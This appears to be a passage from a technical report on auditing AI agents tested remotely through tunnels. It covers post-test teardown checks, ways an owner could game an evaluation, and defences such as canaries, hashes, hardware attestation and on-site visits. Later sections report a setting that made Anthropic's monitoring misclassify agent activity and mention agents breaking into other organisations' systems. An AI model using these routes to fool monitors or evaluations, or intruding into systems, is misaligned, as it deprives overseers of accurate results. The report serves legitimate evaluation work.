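1. Call the old address from a phone on mobile data. With ngrok, the reply should be the "endpoint is offline" error. A 403 suggests that the address rule is still active, and so is the endpoint. Anthropic's tunnels are an exception because Anthropic accepts connections to them only from Claude. Their owners can check the archive date in the tunnel's record instead.

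2. Start the tunnel client with the old token, pointing it at a port where no program listens. The relay should refuse the token. If the client connects, the empty port keeps the agent out of reach while the owner stops the client and has the token revoked.

3. Change the endpoint secret, start the adapter without a tunnel and send it the old secret from the same machine. The adapter should refuse it. A call from outside can't test this once the tunnel has closed.

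4. List the running processes and containers, restart the laptop and list them again. ngrok notes that a vendor may have installed its client as a background service, which survives a restart. The owner can then delete the sandbox and its temporary files.

5. List the remaining tunnels. pyngrok, a Python package that controls ngrok's client, can list those open in that client, while the relay account may show tunnels on other machines too. A closed tunnel can stay on a list for a while, because Cloudflare tracks connections for several minutes after they end. It marks them as waiting to reconnect.

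6. Ask the evaluator to confirm in writing that it has deleted the address, the secret and the saved settings, that it has revoked the token, and when it will delete the transcripts. LangWatch recommends storing an agent's login credential separately from the settings that refer to it, so the owner should ask about both.

The owner can't verify the sixth item alone. An account with the evaluator may show that a setting has been deleted, but not whether a copy remains in a backup or log. If the tunnel ran in the evaluator's relay account, the owner can't see that account's list of tunnels. The token test in step 2 covers only the token the owner received, not others the evaluator may have issued for the same address. A relay record showing the time of revocation is better evidence than a promise, though it still comes from the evaluator. Changing the endpoint secret, and any real key the agent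 could reach, makes any old copies the evaluator has kept useless.

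## Whether the evaluator can trust a test run on hardware it does not control

The evaluator also has to rely on the owner's promises. It receives only the messages that pass through the tunnel, so it can't tell whether the answers come from the agent the owner uses every day. The owner could connect a more cautious agent, change the agent's instructions halfway through the test, have the adapter replace risky answers, or repeat the test until the score improves.

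An owner who tests for their own benefit has no reason to cheat but can make the same changes by accident.

| What happens | When the owner tests for their own use | When customers or regulators rely on the result |
|---|---|---|
| A different agent answers | Usually an accident, such as an old version left running | The score describes an agent that nobody will use |
| The agent changes midway | A colleague edits the instructions, and the score mixes two versions | The owner can switch to a cautious version for the hostile prompts |
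| The adapter filters answers | Harmless if the filter also runs in daily use | The owner can remove the filter afterwards |
| The owner repeats the test | The owner may mistake luck for improvement | The owner can publish only the best score |

Repeating a test can mislead even an honest owner. Suppose an agent has an 80% chance of resisting each of 100 independent attacks. Its score has a standard deviation of four points, so the best of ten runs will average about 86%. An owner who adjusts the instructions before each run may credit the adjustments with the extra six points. Trask and colleagues report that one company tried 27 variants on Chatbot Arena. With 27 equally good variants on this test, the best score would average about 88%.

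When others rely on the result, the owner has a motive to deceive. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 Reuters report about Meta's public library of advertisements. Japanese regulators searched the library for scam adverts using particular keywords and celebrity names. Meta tracked those terms, repeatedly ran the same searches and deleted the adverts it found. The library then looked clean, although Meta had not filtered out scams systematically.

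An owner may need to alter very few answers to pass a test. If an agent resists 376 of 400 attacks (94%), altering four answers raises its score to a pass mark of 95%. Godinot and colleagues show that fairness tests are similarly fragile. With 400 questions divided equally between two groups of people, altering two answers can hide a one-percentage-point difference in how often each group gets a favourable decision.

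### Hashes, surprise and signed logs

A hash is a short number calculated from a file, and it changes if even one character of the file changes. Before and after the test, the evaluator can ask for the hashes of the agent's program, instructions and settings, along with the name and version of its model. Comparing the two lists reveals most accidental changes.

These hashes prove little if the owner is dishonest, because software on the owner's machine calculates them. That software could hash the approved folder while an agent in another folder answers the questions, or it could send hashes saved last month. The hashes also don't cover a hosted model, which its provider can change without changing any files on the owner's machine.

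Hashes are more useful as a commitment. If the owner declares them before the test and later delivers the agent to a customer, the customer can hash the delivered files. A match shows that the customer received the declared agent. It doesn't show that this agent took the test, but the customer can rerun some of the test questions and compare the results.

Unpredictable questions keep the owner from preparing answers, but they do less to stop the owner from substituting a different model. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, describe how a company that sells access to a model could recognise well-known test questions, send them to the advertised model and give other users a cheaper one. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) warns that specially constructed questions can be recognised too, so an auditor's questions should look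 ordinary. Ordinary-looking questions don't help much in a tunnel session, because the owner knows that every message arriving through the tunnel is part of a test.

The evaluator could try to recognise a substitute by its writing style. Cai and colleagues report that earlier classifiers identified which of several different models wrote a text about 98% of the time, and could tell larger from smaller models in the same family about 80% of the time. But in their own tests, classifiers did no better than chance at telling models from versions compressed to save memory. Asking the agent which model it uses is even less reliable, because one line of instructions can make it give a false name. The substitute may also be the same model, made more cautious by an extra paragraph of instructions, a change these experiments didn't test. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) calls for more rigorous study of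 the limits of such fingerprinting.

Godinot and colleagues suggest hiding "canaries" in the test, which are questions whose genuine answers the evaluator already knows. If the owner alters m of n answers and the test contains k canaries, the chance of catching at least one alteration is

1 − (1 − qm/n)^k

where q is the probability that the owner can't recognise a canary. With 20 perfectly hidden canaries among 400 questions, the evaluator would catch an owner who altered 40 answers 88% of the time, but one who altered two only about 10% of the time.

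To improve these odds, Godinot and colleagues have the owner answer a much larger pool of questions. The evaluator then uses private information retrieval, a form of encryption that lets it fetch answers without revealing which ones it chose. Since the owner doesn't know which answers count, they must alter many more to change the score, and each alteration may hit a canary.

Godinot and colleagues developed this method for classifiers, whose answers cost almost nothing. If an agent's answers cost 20 cents each, a pool of 4,000 questions would cost $800, compared with $80 for 400 questions. The evaluator also needs a source of genuine answers. It can get them from a public service by questioning it as an ordinary user, but it can't do this with a private agent on a laptop. Hiding which answers count also makes no difference if a more cautious agent answers the whole pool.

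The owner needs some notice to start the tunnel client, but the evaluator could pick a random time and give only ten minutes. Such short notice makes it harder to type answers by hand or borrow a stronger agent for an hour, though it doesn't stop an owner who keeps a cautious agent ready for tests. *Fairness Auditing* (2026) examines a more general version of this problem, in which a company passes an audit with one model and deploys another that agrees with it only on the questions asked. Repeated sessions with new questions leave less room for the two models to differ, but no finite number of sessions can guarantee that they match.

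A digital signature shows who signed a log and whether anyone has changed it since. Like a hash, it doesn't show that the log was accurate to begin with, because the owner can sign a false entry as easily as a true one. If each entry includes the hash of the one before, deleting an entry breaks the chain. The evaluator should receive each new hash immediately, or the owner could rewrite the whole chain before handing it over.

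For repeated tests, the evaluator's own records are better evidence than the owner's log. The evaluator can number every session and publish all the results for each version. The owner could still rehearse in private with recorded questions.

### Attestation by the hardware

Attestation moves the job of reporting what is running from the owner's software to the processor. It relies on a secure enclave, which encrypts a program's memory so that the machine's operator can't read it. Trask and colleagues describe the process in detail:

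1. The chip's manufacturer builds secret numbers into it. The chip derives a private signing key from them, and the manufacturer issues a certificate for the matching public key.
2. When the enclave starts, each layer of software hashes the next before handing over control, from the firmware up to the application. These hashes are the "measurements".
3. The enclave creates a fresh pair of encryption keys, and the evaluator sends it a random number.
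4. The enclave returns a report with the measurements, the random number and the new public key. The signature comes from a key that traces back to the manufacturer.
5. The evaluator checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate, confirms that the random number is its own, and compares the measurements with the values it expects.
6. If everything matches, the evaluator encrypts its questions so that only this enclave can read them.

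The random number prevents the owner from reusing an old report. The evaluator, or someone it trusts, finds the expected measurements by building the same software from its public source code with a procedure that always produces identical files. Without such a procedure, the evaluator would know the software's hash but not what the software did.

The evaluator still has to trust the chip's manufacturer, whose lowest-level software is closed-source and whose secret keys could leak. It also has to trust the software the chip measured. If that software allows remote logins, an administrator could change the program after the chip signed the report.

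The measurements may also leave out the most important part of an agent, its model. If the agent sends its prompts to a hosted model, the enclave can confirm which code sends them but not which model replies. The enclave also needs to hash any instructions and notes that the owner loads after start-up.

The owner's physical access to the machine is a more serious problem. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* describes WireTap, a September 2025 attack on Intel's older enclaves. Researchers used less than $1,000 of equipment and took under 45 minutes to extract a signing key that let them forge valid reports. A month later, TEE.fail extended the attack to newer memory and, according to SecurityWeek, broke attestation on current Intel and AMD processors and on Nvidia's graphics processors. Intel and AMD responded that their products aren't designed to withstand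 attackers with physical access.

That response is reasonable for a company renting a server in a guarded data centre, but in a tunnel test the person who wants a good score has the machine on their desk. Ordinary laptops also lack the enclaves described here, which are built into server processors. A result that regulators will rely on should therefore come from an enclave at a cloud provider that neither side controls. The owner would have to move the agent there, which would lose the main advantage of a tunnel.

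### Trials with two organisations

In 2024, OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops software for studying confidential data, tested an enclave with Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute (now the UK AI Security Institute). *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* (Trask, Yesilyurt et al.) describes the trial. Anthropic supplied GPT-2, an old public model, as a stand-in for its own, and the institute supplied five rows from a public biology dataset. As in the Dailymotion project, a researcher wrote the evaluation code using mock material. After both sides approved the code, the enclave ran it and returned the results to the researcher.

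Beers and Toner put the running time at under two hours. OpenMined gives a more precise figure of 28 minutes and 3 seconds for the whole process with everyone on a call. Transferring the files and running the code took only 1 minute and 11 seconds of that. People spent the rest agreeing on what to run, and a dispute over real secrets would probably take much longer.

Both sides also had to open their firewalls to incoming connections from each other, which a tunnel avoids. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, the trial did not achieve its central goal of protecting two organisations' actual secrets.

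A 2026 pilot with Google DeepMind used real secrets. The auditing institute AVERI tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite with prompts that no model had processed before, and Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a separate test with its own prompts. In the AVERI test, the model processed the prompts inside an enclave on Google's cloud. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) states that Google cannot see the evaluator's prompts.

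Trask and colleagues are more cautious in their technical report on the pilot. AVERI could not inspect all the code that ran the model, because removing Google's proprietary parts would have taken too much work. Outsiders also could not fully rebuild the enclave's operating system to check its measurements, and Google's own services signed and verified the attestation report. Google owned the model, operated the machines and vouched for the enclave. AVERI accepted this set-up knowing that it had not inspected all the code, but the pilot is weak evidence that an evaluator could catch a dishonest owner.

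Some evaluators want to examine a model's internal computations as well as its answers. They hope to find abilities that the model hides during ordinary tests. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations*, a proposal from 2026, combines three parts for this purpose:

- An enclave protects the model and the evaluator's material.
- A standard interface gives the evaluator selected signals from inside the model without revealing the raw parameters, the numbers that make up the model.
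- A controlled exit limits how much information the evaluator can take away, so that it can't reconstruct the model from many small measurements.

The proposal sets out three ways to divide trust between the parties. It describes the enclave technology as ready for use, but developers still have to build and test the interface.

Early measurements come from Pour Demain, a Brussels think tank that has developed a similar design. *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* (McCann-Sayles and Verma, 2026) reports that a model took 33–38% longer to run inside an enclave than outside one when a tool was recording its internal activity. Nvidia's enclave technology normally adds 5–7% to the running time. The tool requires the main processor to send the graphics processor its instructions one at a time, and the enclave encrypts the traffic between them.

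The tool adds nearly twice as much time as the enclave. In one comparison, a run took 0.445 seconds normally, 1.567 seconds with the tool, and 2.168 seconds with both the tool and the enclave, almost five times as long as normal. McCann-Sayles and Verma, whose company sells the enclave service, expect that changes to the tool could reduce the delay.

None of these projects ensures that customers later get the model that passed. Beers and Toner list, as a future feature, a check that an audited model has not been swapped for an unaudited one. *Attestable Audits* (2025) proposes a public registry of signed results, which users could check to confirm that they are dealing with a compliant system. Running benchmarks in its prototype cost 2.2 times as much as on an ordinary processor. An agent whose owner edits its instructions every week would need a new registry entry after each edit.

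### An evaluation program that runs on the agent's own files

An evaluator can also examine the text files that guide an agent, without sending it any prompts. Leshin, Shah and Timmis (2026), in *Tracking the Behavioral Trajectories of Adapting Agents*, present a protocol for "skill files", which tell an agent how to carry out particular tasks. It detects whether an edit makes the agent more likely to seek passwords and other sensitive data:

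1. Agent A asks a server that both sides trust to evaluate agent B.
2. Agent B regularly asks the server for work and accepts the request. It receives a program in a container, identified by its hash.
3. Agent B runs the program on its skill files from before and after the edit. The program turns each version into a list of 4,096 numbers that represents its meaning, and agent B sends the server the difference between the lists.
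4. The server calculates the score and returns it to agent A.

The server calculates the score by multiplying each number in the difference by a weight, adding the products and adding a constant. Leshin and colleagues fitted the weights to 68 pairs of files, which they made by editing 63 public skills. When they left out each pair in turn and predicted it from the others, the method got the direction of the change right for 62 of the 68 pairs (91.2%). Simple keyword rules were right for 63.2% of the pairs, and GPT-5.4 was right for all of them. The method's advantage over a large model is that it is fast and always gives the same score for the same input.

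Both agents make only outgoing connections, so neither needs a tunnel. Since the evaluator sends no hostile prompts, it can't trick the agent into deleting a file during the test. Because the work is split, the scoring weights stay on the server, where agent B can't change them.

Agent B can still alter its input. Its owner can run the program on a harmless set of files while the agent uses others, or leave out the worst file. The owner could also skip the program and send the numbers from an earlier, harmless edit. Leshin and colleagues acknowledge that the protocol doesn't protect against fake or hidden files, and intend it for parties that already cooperate.

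One proposal is to link evaluations with hashes, so that the "before" file in each one must match the "after" file in the last, and to add a single hash that covers the whole set of files. Both measures would make it harder to change the files between evaluations, but an owner who maintains a false set from the start would still pass. To prevent this, the agent and the evaluation program would have to read the same files inside an enclave whose measurements the server checks.

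The trial of the complete system didn't test any of this, because one agent played both A and B. Agent A never received the skill files, but the container sent their text to an AI service on Google's cloud to turn it into numbers.

### Evaluators inside the organisation

An evaluator who works on the owner's premises can observe much more than messages. Charnock and colleagues call such visits embedded assessments. The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI had committed to hosting them before their paper appeared.

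The strongest argument for these visits is the access they give evaluators. During its visit to Anthropic, METR found that changing one setting made the company's monitoring system misclassify internal agents' activity, so it was much less likely to check them. METR described the flaw as "highly non-obvious" to anyone unfamiliar with Anthropic's systems. A remote evaluator would have needed a copy of those systems and a way to verify that it was accurate and up to date. Evaluators on site can also compare what staff tell them with what they observe.

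Working on site doesn't guarantee full access. In July and August 2026, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the break-in at Hugging Face. They could not question the model involved, as an evaluator can in a remote test, or directly examine the relevant infrastructure data. They also had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable.

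Charnock and colleagues argue that remote access often exposes credentials over the internet, where thieves can use stolen keys for months. Evaluators can instead visit the company and work on one of its computers in a supervised room. The argument for visiting is persuasive when evaluators need a model's parameters or internal signals, because a leak could be disastrous. It is less persuasive for a small office agent, because an adapter with one route and a token that expires after 90 minutes exposes less information than a visitor would overhear.

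Embedded assessments also cost more. The developer has to vet the evaluators, provide equipment and workspace, and assign staff to help them. Few organisations have qualified people to send. Charnock and colleagues expect the benefits to outweigh the costs, which is plausible for companies whose agents have already broken into other organisations' systems. But an evaluator with hundreds of small customers can't spend three weeks with each. It can send them all the same tests through tunnels.

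A short visit by the evaluator may be a reasonable compromise when a customer will rely on a laptop agent's score. The evaluator could watch the owner install the declared version in an empty sandbox, check the hashes with its own software on a separate computer, and stay until the test ends. This would take one person a few hours and make substitution and hand-typed answers much harder. The owner could still change the agent afterwards, so the customer would also need the right to repeat some of the tests on the version it receives.
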